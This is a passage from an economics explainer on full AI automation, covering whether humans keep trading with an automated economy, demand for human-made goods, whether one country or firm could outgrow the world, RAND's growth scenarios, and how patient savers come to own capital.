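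Once machines are more reliable than people, the same multiplication counts against people. If a plant has ten steps and machines get each one right 99.9 percent of the time, about 99 percent of its products are good. If a person who is right 95 percent of the time takes over one step, this falls to 94 percent. A plant that could make $1 million of goods a day would lose about $49,000 a day by employing that person, and a larger plant would lose more, so neither would want the worker even for free.

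Trammell made this point in a conversation with Imas and Patel, who added that future production lines may be designed for machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. In related work on handovers, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that comparative advantage can fail to determine who does a step when AI carries out consecutive steps as an unbroken chain. A firm may give AI a middle step that a person is relatively good at, because it saves more by not interrupting the chain.

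These costs don't rule out trade between the two economies, but they make people more likely to sell finished goods, or services to each other, than to work in automated factories. Laws can also reserve jobs for people, as they do with judges and licensed professionals. Imas expects such rules to keep people in some jobs, whereas Trammell thinks the rules are temporary, because political systems run by AI may outcompete those that require people.

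### A model in which trade stops

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which the most capable agents bring the others no benefit. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, each of which can be a person, an AI or a whole country. Each dollar an agent spends with a given seller brings it a fixed amount of utility. The agent divides its spending among sellers in constant proportions, which it chooses to maximize its long-run utility, taking account of where the money ends up.

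If two agents buy everything from each other, each holds half the money in the long run. If one agent buys only from itself while the other keeps buying from it, the first eventually collects all the money. Buying from the other agent is therefore worthwhile only if a dollar spent that way brings at least twice as much utility as a dollar the agent spends buying from itself. Unless this is true for both agents, the only equilibrium is no trade.

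A larger example has two powerful AIs and two people, and every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs never buy from the people, so money that a person spends on an AI never comes back, and a person who keeps buying from AIs ends up with none. In every equilibrium, each AI buys from itself or the other AI, and each person buys from themselves or the other person. In another example, an agent gets 9.8 units of utility per dollar from one seller and 1 from another. The agent still does best to spend everything with the second seller, because that seller spends half its own money with the agent, while the first spends only 1 percent.

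The result depends heavily on the fixed utility per dollar. In a real market, if money left the human economy, human wages and prices would fall, and an AI that wouldn't buy a chair for $20 might buy one for $2. The model rules this out. It also treats everything an agent sells as a single product, so people can't specialise in what they are relatively good at. Because only the long run counts in the model, a person would turn down a cure for a fatal disease today to avoid eventually running out of money. Cai and colleagues list distinct products, discounting and a growing money supply as future work.

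With flexible prices, trade would stop only if people owned and made nothing that the automated economy would buy at any price. The O-ring argument makes this conceivable for labour, but it is harder to imagine for land. If trade did stop, people would be as well off as in an isolated economy with the same resources, so they would lose the gains from trade but be no poorer than before.

### Goods that need a person

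People may also want things because another person provides them. Trammell calls these "human-intrinsic goods", and Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls the part of the economy that supplies them the "relational sector". Besides artists, he includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and many others whose attention or presence is part of what customers pay for. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, concluded this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store.

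Imas bases his main argument on history. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin and colleagues that rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for the rest. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will become richer in real terms, and Imas expects them to spend more on work done by other people. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

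Imas also has evidence from an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for a physical art print. They told different groups that a person or an AI had made the print, and that it was the only copy or one of 500. Being the only copy raised the value of the human-made print by 44 percent and the value of the AI-made print by 21 percent. Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the AI print, which doesn't match the 21 percent figure in his essay. Either way, rarity adds more value to a human-made print, perhaps because people assume that an AI could always make another.

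The experiment shows a premium for one kind of object, but not how much people would spend on human nurses if robots were equally good. Rarity can also make machine-made goods more valuable. In earlier experiments related to *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2020), people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't have it, even though the product was the same.

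Surveys are more favourable to human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person, though their answers didn't commit them to paying. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses 542,208 guesses by 11,123 people about which of 50 pictures a person had made. They tended to prefer pictures they believed a person had made, but AI had made the two they most often named as favourites. The premium seems to depend on buyers believing that a person made the work, so human artists would need a way to prove it.

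### New goods keep arriving

Trammell takes the argument for human-intrinsic goods seriously enough to give it a mathematical form. Suppose people's utility from machine-made goods K and human services L is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

In this example, human services provide at most 1 unit of utility, and everything else provides at most 10. With L fixed at 1 and prices reflecting the value of one more unit, people spend 9 percent of their money on human services when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and almost 99 percent when K is 10. The share rises because people have so many machine-made goods that another one is nearly worthless, while an evening with a good singer is as enjoyable as before.

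He nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. That didn't happen, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. New goods like these keep raising the 10 in the formula. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today, although nobody else could make it and the company could restrict its supply. Rivals developed new drinks instead of just making more of an existing one. Intelligent machines could invent new goods much faster.

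Human services also take time to enjoy. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, a human concert may not be worth an evening even if the ticket is free. Other things besides human labour would also be scarce. Buyers could bid up the price of land, historical artefacts or fast travel lanes, or spend more on armies and lawsuits, where the advantage comes from having more than a rival. Trammell notes that mining is 1.2 percent of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent. He grants that some human goods may be irreplaceable, since people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play better.

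Imas replies that he claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, not that labour's overall share will hold up. The relevant sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, and the very rich already spend heavily on handmade clothes and personal attention. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answers that the rich have probably always spent more than the poor on human performers, yet people still spend almost nothing on them despite being hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. Rich people's purchases today show how a larger budget affects spending on today's goods, but they can't show what people will buy after centuries of invention.

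Trammell makes the stronger case about labour's long-run share, but singers are a narrow test. Nursing and teaching are large sectors today, and nobody knows how much of their income comes from people paying for human contact and how much from the lack of machines that can do the work. Imas himself says economists lack the data. He proposes asking patients, for example, what they would pay to have a doctor deliver a diagnosis if machines did everything else.

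Even a strong preference for human company may not keep the human share of world output high. Patel observes that people would spend some of their money on teachers and baristas and some on automated goods, while machines that build factories for other machines don't need baristas. Money would leave the human economy more easily than it came back. People can earn income by selling human-intrinsic goods to each other, but to keep buying from the automated economy, they would need to sell it something or own some of its capital.

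### How far machines already reproduce without labour

An automated economy is independent of human workers only if it can replace its own machines. A factory without employees may still depend on people elsewhere to make its components or robots. Network-adjusted capital shares account for this by adding up what goes to workers and to owners of capital at every stage of a product's supply chain.

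Suppose a factory with no employees sells a computer for $100. Its owners keep $40 and spend $60 on components and replacement machines, whose makers pay $45 in wages and keep $15. Capital receives all the income earned in the factory, but only $55 of the $100 earned along the whole chain. An official series such as FRED's *Capital Share for Manufacturing*, which covers American makers of computers and peripherals, counts only the capital that the industry uses, so it can't be used to measure the labour that went into the industry's supplies.

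According to Trammell, the network-adjusted capital share for American computers and electronics is about 50 percent and has been very stable. Labour still receives about half of what buyers pay for these products, which are among the most automated in the economy. This fits the weak-links account of why computing didn't accelerate growth, and suggests the self-contained machine economy in the dual model has hardly begun. Trammell expects the capital share for some goods to reach 100 percent eventually, when machines can run the entire supply chain and nobody minds that they do.

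Capital's share of income in the robot and chip supply chain is an imperfect measure of automation. A chip designer with few competitors can raise that share by charging high prices, without automating anything. Scarce specialists can keep labour's share high by earning more, even as machines take over most of the tasks. A rising capital share would still be one of the more useful warnings that machines were starting to produce more machines without people, especially if the number of workers along the chain fell at the same time. Labour's share of the whole economy could still rise if people quickly had enough of the automated goods and shifted their spending to human services.

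### Who would buy the output?

A common objection to this is that an economy without wages has no customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates it with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 of each a day. When machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle and output falls.

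He then gives a numerical example of a larger economy. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Labour's share of income is 60 percent, so people on average spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. Spending that doesn't depend on current income starts at 38, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts prices by 30 percent, which raises this fixed spending only to 40, and reduces labour's share to 5 percent. The average spent from each extra dollar drops to 23.5 cents, and output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

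This calculation assumes that owners neither spend their savings nor invest them. When Imas adds investment, more than half of output has to go into new capital to keep output at 100, up from 15 percent. He considers this unrealistic unless profitable investments become much more common. But full automation would create such investments, as in the AK model, where some of the example economies invested half their output. Owners who have had enough fish could still want power stations, rockets or larger data centres, so demand can come from within the automated economy. Imas also thinks that new consumer goods would appear and that governments would step in with transfers or public investment funds long before output halved.

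He concludes that negative growth is unlikely, though weak demand could slow an expansion. A sudden wave of layoffs could still cause a recession, particularly if investors were slow to respond or interest rates couldn't fall far enough. Such a recession would be a problem of adjustment, and it seems much more plausible that it would last a few years than fifty.

Output could also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save for retirement and their savings pay for the country's capital. Longer-lasting software raises wages at first, but then competes with the workers. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent before falling to 4.2 percent below its starting level, and the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off. The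 decline depends on workers being the main savers, but in a highly automated economy most income would go to owners, who tend to save more of it.

On the island, output would recover if the owners used their idle machines to build ships. But the 100 workers would still have no income unless they owned some of the machines or could sell the owners something other than fish and coconuts.

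## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A national government could tax automated production and share the proceeds with everyone in the country, but no government has that power over the whole world. If one country automated first and its growth kept accelerating, it could end up producing almost all of the world's output, and people elsewhere would have no say in how it used its position.

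In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing its economy, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that country.

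### How a lead could widen

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size doesn't change. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow 2 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Full automation need not change this. In the AK model, a large country grows no faster than a small one with the same technology and saving rate. A country that automates early gains a large but finite lead. If it grows 20 percent a year while the others grow 2 percent, and they reach 20 percent ten years later, its size relative to theirs rises about fivefold and then stays constant.

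Davidson's argument needs growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. He expects this because of the feedback loop described earlier, in which output pays for more machine workers, who in turn raise output. He represents it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, with k = 0.01.

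| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth | Follower's output | Follower's growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, so this equation too breaks down before then. The follower reaches the leader's starting size that same year, because it follows the same curve, always 50 years behind. A fixed delay means a much larger gap in output when growth is fast.

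Davidson also gives an example without infinities. At 3 percent growth, an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both speed up until they double in size every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

The most doubtful premise of the argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that a country's growth depends on its own size. Historically it hasn't. Switzerland, for example, became much richer than India despite being far smaller. The main objections to the argument rest on the fact that small countries can use ideas and machines from the rest of the world.

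### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while the others continued, the equation implies that the other 75 percent would grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then refuse any deal that would let the others keep up, whereas a smaller one would lose by stopping trade and so can't demand terms that raise its share.

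Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If American output also rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce about 73 percent of world output. The same relative growth would raise China's share from about 20 percent to about 67 percent. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and Britain built an empire during that time.

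A bloc of countries would need less growth than a single country to outproduce the rest of the world. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce 50.5 percent of world output, though without Australia their share would fall below half.

### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country can make everything its growth requires. Chips are the standard example, since they are made in many specialised steps in different countries. If the United States lost access to the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build the machines itself.

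Davidson replies that the other side would suffer too. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output by two-thirds, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to negotiate a better deal. He thinks the loss could be brief in an economy that doubles every year or even every week.

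This reply works only if both sides lose about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses half. Each is left with 20 percent of the original world output, and the lead is gone. Recovery may also be slower than Davidson suggests. An economy that doubles every year takes about 19 months to recover from a two-thirds loss. If a smaller economy also grows more slowly, as in his equation, recovery takes almost three years.

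### Copying and selling

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of techniques from their developers to others who copy, buy or steal them. Followers can copy techniques that the leader has to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for decades.

AI techniques seem particularly easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

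To keep foreigners from learning its technology, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. Each sale makes the country richer but also teaches foreigners something about the technology, and the seller doesn't bear that loss. A ban would therefore make the country poorer in the short run while raising its share of future world output. Davidson doubts that Americans would accept a ban to dominate other democracies. He thinks a ban is more plausible if a small group took power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the government, or if the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. He sees export controls on AI chips as a first step in that direction.

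Even a determined government would find such a policy expensive, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If a single American company controlled the AI, it could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains.

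In either case, the robots' output would count as German. US companies could therefore come to own much of what the world produced even if the United States didn't outgrow the world in output. Davidson raises this possibility but doesn't settle it.

How much copying helps a follower also depends on how fast the leader is growing. If the leader's economy grows 2 percent a year, a follower that takes four months to copy a new machine is hardly behind. If the leader's economy doubles every month, it will be 16 times as large by then and will probably have replaced the machine. Good AI would help the follower copy faster, but perhaps not fast enough if the leader kept its best systems to itself.

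### The danger of setting a precedent

Suppose 100 people each control 1 percent of the world's output. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives several reasons they might join anyway. Some people take such risks, as coups show, and AI might help the members make promises they can't break. He puts more weight on a shared ideology, which could hold a bloc together, and on a national government's power to stop half its economy from breaking away. A government probably does have that power. Ideology seems a weaker bond, since democracies have often had trade disputes with each other.

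Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to limit diffusion. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the United States or a US-led bloc from passing 90 percent of world output.

### Unclaimed resources and a single company

If technology has ultimate limits, even a lead of this size could be temporary, because the leader would reach the limits first and stop growing, and the others would eventually catch up. Davidson separately argues that they might not, because the leader could use its lead to claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it would keep that share even after others had copied all its machines.

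The argument is stronger on how a country could make a lead permanent than on how it could gain one. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the resources, particularly if other countries realised what was at stake. It could take nearly all of them only if moving first gave it a decisive advantage, which Davidson thinks is plausible but doesn't try to prove.

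Davidson also applies the idea to a single company. He values the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. But Davidson estimates that soon after full automation, capital would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He has since become less sceptical, because the company's AI might improve much further before the nine months began. He still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

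### RAND's two worlds

Davidson's equation shows how economies could diverge, but he doesn't use it to estimate how far they would. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but can't replace them. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job, including research, and their number grows with investment in computing hardware.

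Many of the model's inputs are highly uncertain, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. On average, Agent World grows 5.8 percent a year and Tool World 2.0 percent. By 2045, average output in Agent World is 3.55 times that of Tool World.

These two results are consistent, even though an economy that grows 5.8 percent a year for 20 years ends up only about 2.1 times as large as one that grows 2 percent. The reported multiple is higher because growth compounds, so a few runs with extremely fast growth raise average output much more than they raise the average growth rate.

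Suppose that in nine runs out of ten Agent World grows 2.6 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and in the tenth it grows 14.6 points faster. The average gap is 3.8 points. After 20 years, Agent World is 1.65 times as large as Tool World in the nine runs and 14.5 times as large in the tenth. The average of these ratios is 2.9, whereas a gap of 3.8 points in every run would give a ratio of only 2.1.

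Sytsma's actual results are even more skewed, and in some runs Agent World becomes several orders of magnitude larger. The median gap is 2.6 points, so in a typical run Agent World is about two-thirds larger by 2045. That would still be a remarkable difference between two countries that started out equal, but it is much smaller than the headline suggests.

The outcome depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing hardware can run, a number Sytsma varies by a factor of a thousand. The share of output spent on the hardware also matters a good deal. There seems to be a threshold. Growth improves only slightly when AI agents make up less than a quarter of all researchers, but when they make up at least 90 percent, the gap in growth exceeds 25 percentage points a year by 2045. Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of the runs, because the agents are inefficient and computing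 power is scarce.

Tool World and Agent World are alternative futures for the same economy, so they do not trade with or copy each other. In the model, the agents are also assumed to be safe, and society is assumed to adapt to them without disruption. Sytsma calculates that safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current output would be enough to justify keeping AI as a tool until 2045. A real country would also have to consider what it could lose by falling behind a neighbour that had chosen agents.

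### The end of catch-up growth

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' underused labour, which becomes much more productive once a country imports modern equipment and methods. In the textbook formula for output, if capital's share of income (α) is one-third and two countries use the same technology, an extra machine earns four times the return in the country with an eighth as much capital per worker. Bad institutions and poor schooling often reduce this advantage, but where conditions are good, investors have a strong reason to build factories in poor countries.

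Under full automation the advantage disappears. If Y = AK, a machine earns the same return in every country, however many workers live there. Trammell and Patel conclude that each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with.

If a poor country could copy all the leader's techniques for free and saved the same share of its income, it would grow exactly as fast as the leader, so the gap would stop widening but wouldn't close. To catch up, the country would have to save a larger share than the leader or receive capital from abroad, and foreign investors would expect to keep the profits.

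Some countries could become poorer in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI is likely to reduce the need for both labour and natural resources, which are what many developing countries sell. Suppose a country exports shirts at $10 each to pay for medicines, and automated factories elsewhere cut the price to $4. The country now has to sell two and a half times as many shirts to buy the same medicines, unless AI makes the medicines cheaper too.

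Within a country, the government can tax those who gain from a new technology and compensate those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no comparable system exists between countries, so a whole country could lose and receive no compensation. They think China has changed enough to be among the winners. For many other countries, AI could halt or reverse decades of convergence with rich countries, and exporting manufactured goods, which made much of East Asia prosperous, may no longer be a way out of poverty.

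Countries with the right natural resources might do better. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the region's oil, not its workers. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and that foreigners own roughly half of those in South Africa, for example. They expect natural resources' share of world income to rise if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the available land, though this could take a long time.

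### How far AI has spread

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) considers whether AI could widen the economic gap between countries as the Industrial Revolution did. The council advises the American president, and the paper promotes his policies, but it also collects useful figures. It reviews estimates that AI will raise GDP by about 1 to 45 percent, mostly within ten years.

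Even the highest of these estimates would leave the United States well short of Davidson's threshold. If American output rose by 45 percent and no other country's output grew, the American share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 33 percent. But the estimates assume that AI replaces people only partially, and the council largely leaves full automation out of its analysis.

The United States has a much larger lead in investment than in output. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although Chinese public spending, estimated at $56 billion in 2025, made up some of the difference. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, but this figure is uncertain because the dataset behind it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the total.

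The United States has also tried to limit China's access to hardware through export controls on AI chips and key equipment, which it introduced in October 2022 and tightened in October 2023 and December 2024. The council reports that developers still trained almost all Chinese models on American hardware. The United States and its partners have also formed Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains. Its members include Japan, which makes chip equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. The alliance resembles the kind of bloc Davidson describes, but this doesn't show that its members want to outgrow everyone else.

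Models spread much faster than hardware. The council cites a Microsoft estimate that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, but that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by 11 months.

Another measure is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, the lag was about three months in October 2025. For cyber capabilities it was six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar British government estimate of four to seven months.

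Open models may be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not. Many of the best open models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so the lag also roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States in AI. The gap between the countries would be larger than this lag if American companies kept their strongest models to themselves.

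On this evidence, knowledge of how to build AI spreads to other countries within months, while most of the computing power remains in one country. A country that is behind can download a model but still needs chips and electricity to run millions of copies. The rapid spread of knowledge counts against Davidson's scenario while growth depends mainly on ideas, but less so once growth depends on the number of machines a country has.

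The Council of Economic Advisers reports that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of all generative AI use in 2024, partly because they lack electricity, while middle-income countries accounted for half.

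## Why the most patient savers tend to end up with the capital

A robot plant in one country can belong to a pension fund in another, so a country's share of output doesn't determine how much wealth its people hold. Owners spend part of what their capital earns and reinvest the rest, and those who reinvest more own a growing share of the total. Economists have argued since the 1920s that the most patient savers will eventually own everything.

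### Ramsey's two classes

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to value an enjoyment less because it comes later. Without such discounting, the right amount to save is very large. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300.

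Real families discount the future, some more than others. At the end of his paper, Ramsey imagined families that live forever and differ in their discount rates. He concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Bliss was his name for the point beyond which more income brings no more enjoyment.

Half a century later, Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a modern version of this conjecture. In his model, households live for ever, earn wages and save, and the return on capital falls as they accumulate more. They cannot borrow against their future wages, an assumption that *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* describes as standard in this kind of model.

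Suppose one household has a discount rate of 2 percent, another has 4 percent, and the interest rate is 6 percent. Both save, so capital accumulates and the interest rate falls. When it drops below 4 percent, the less patient household starts to spend its capital, because the interest no longer makes up for waiting. The patient household keeps saving until the interest rate reaches 2 percent. By then it owns all the capital, and the other household lives on its wages.

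Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, show that in their version of the economy the most patient household owns all the capital within a finite time, whatever the households start with. The households without capital aren't necessarily poor, since the patient household's saving has raised wages. If they could borrow, they would eventually be worse off. Ramsey thought that people who discount the future at more than the interest rate would run up debts until their income after interest was only just enough to live on.

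The result depends on each family behaving like a single person who never dies. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs, start work with no capital and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people then own more than others on average, but nobody keeps a fortune long enough to accumulate all the capital. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, assume that households live forever but that new ones arrive with no capital. In some cases the most patient households still own all the capital, while in others less patient households keep some. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

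### What changes after full automation

In Becker's model, the patient household stops saving because its own saving has driven down the return. In the AK model, adding machines neither lowers the return nor raises wages, so Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove this limit on saving.

According to the economist Hayashi, when the interest rate stays constant in the standard model, households divide into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks to nothing, or to the minimum they need to live. If capital earns 10 percent forever, both households in the example keep getting richer, and neither has to sell its capital to the other. But the more patient one gets richer faster, so the other's share of their combined wealth tends to zero. A third household with a discount rate of 12 percent would spend its capital and then have no wages to live on.

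Automation therefore makes life easier for moderately patient owners and much harder for impatient ones. It also affects young people, who today can save from their wages and own some capital by the time they retire. Trammell and Patel expect this way of acquiring capital to disappear. A child's wealth would then depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. If the parents spent the family's capital, their descendants could almost never earn it back.

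Inequality would be high even if everybody saved at the same rate. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel suggest that with equal saving rates, returns and taxes, the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving rates would raise the coefficient further.

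### How long patience takes to pay

Let η describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of consuming another dollar falls by η percent. If their consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to them when η = 1 and a quarter as much when η = 2.

An owner who spends a dollar less today can spend more than a dollar next year, because the dollar earns interest at the rate r. The owner also discounts next year's enjoyment at the rate ρ. Under the best possible plan, moving a dollar from one year to the other brings no gain. Ramsey showed that this requires the value of an extra dollar to fall by r − ρ each year. Since that value falls by η percent for each 1 percent of growth in consumption, consumption has to grow at

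g = (r − ρ)/η.

If r is constant and the owner has no wages, wealth grows at the same rate as consumption. With η = 1, the owner spends a fraction ρ of their wealth each year and reinvests the rest. An owner who earns 5 percent and has a discount rate of 1 percent spends 1 percent of the capital each year, and the capital grows by 4 percent.

The table applies the formula to a small owner with 1 percent of total wealth and a large owner with 99 percent. Both have η = 1.

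| Small owner's return and discount rate | Large owner's return and discount rate | Small owner's lead in growth | Years until they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 1% | 5%, 3% | 2 points | 230 |
| 30%, 1% | 30%, 3% | 2 points | 230 |
| 30%, 3% | 5%, 1% | 23 points | 20 |
| 5%, 1% | 30%, 3% | −23 points | never |

When both owners earn the same return, the return cancels out, and only the difference in patience changes their shares of the wealth. It changes them very slowly. After a century, the small owner in the first row still has less than 7 percent of the wealth, and at η = 2 the wait would be 460 years. Faster growth doesn't shorten the wait, so an automated economy might grow enormously, and perhaps run into physical limits, long before patience had much effect on who owned it.

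A difference in returns can have the same effect within a couple of decades. In the third row, the less patient owner overtakes someone 99 times as rich by earning a higher return. Even a perfectly patient owner, with a discount rate of zero, could increase their wealth by no more than 5 percent a year on a 5 percent return. The rival earning 30 percent would grow their wealth more slowly than that only if their discount rate were over 25 percent.

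The most patient savers end up with the capital only when everyone earns similar returns. If they keep their savings in a slow-growing human-led economy while less patient people own robot factories, the less patient will end up with nearly all the wealth. The patient do better if they can buy into the same factories, because they earn the same 30 percent return and reinvest more of it.

Returns already seem to differ a good deal between investors. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. Rich investors can pay for better managers and buy into companies that don't sell shares to the public. Such companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Even when two investors have the same opportunities, the risks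 they take affect how fast their wealth grows. A betting formula called the Kelly rule describes this effect.

### Owners who never have enough

The other term in the formula, η, also differs from person to person. Suppose one owner has a discount rate of 3 percent and η = 1, while another has 1 percent and η = 2. The second is more patient, but the value they get from extra consumption falls faster as they consume more, so they have less reason to become much richer. If both earn 5 percent, each one's wealth grows by 2 percent a year. If both earn 30 percent, the first's wealth grows by 27 percent and the second's by 14.5 percent. At high returns, the difference in η affects growth more than the difference in patience.

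In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which uses its money to build data centres. Trammell imagines one person who eventually has enough machine-made goods and another who never does, because he wants to explore the universe or turn his head into "a galaxy brain". The second person saves more, so in the long run he has most of the wealth. Because he spends it on machines, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

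Imas accepts the logic for anyone who values accumulation for its own sake, but he doubts that many people do. He says the great industrialists built libraries because they wanted other people to admire them. Patel replies that they built them because they were going to die. Imas also thinks that returns would fall if most people had all the capital they wanted, and that the rich would then consume more.

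Trammell answers that people with unlimited ambitions have always existed but haven't taken over the economy, because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it. He adds that some people have practical reasons never to stop accumulating wealth. Those who compete for political or religious influence need more than their rivals, however much they already have. Utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy beings could also find a use for any amount of money.

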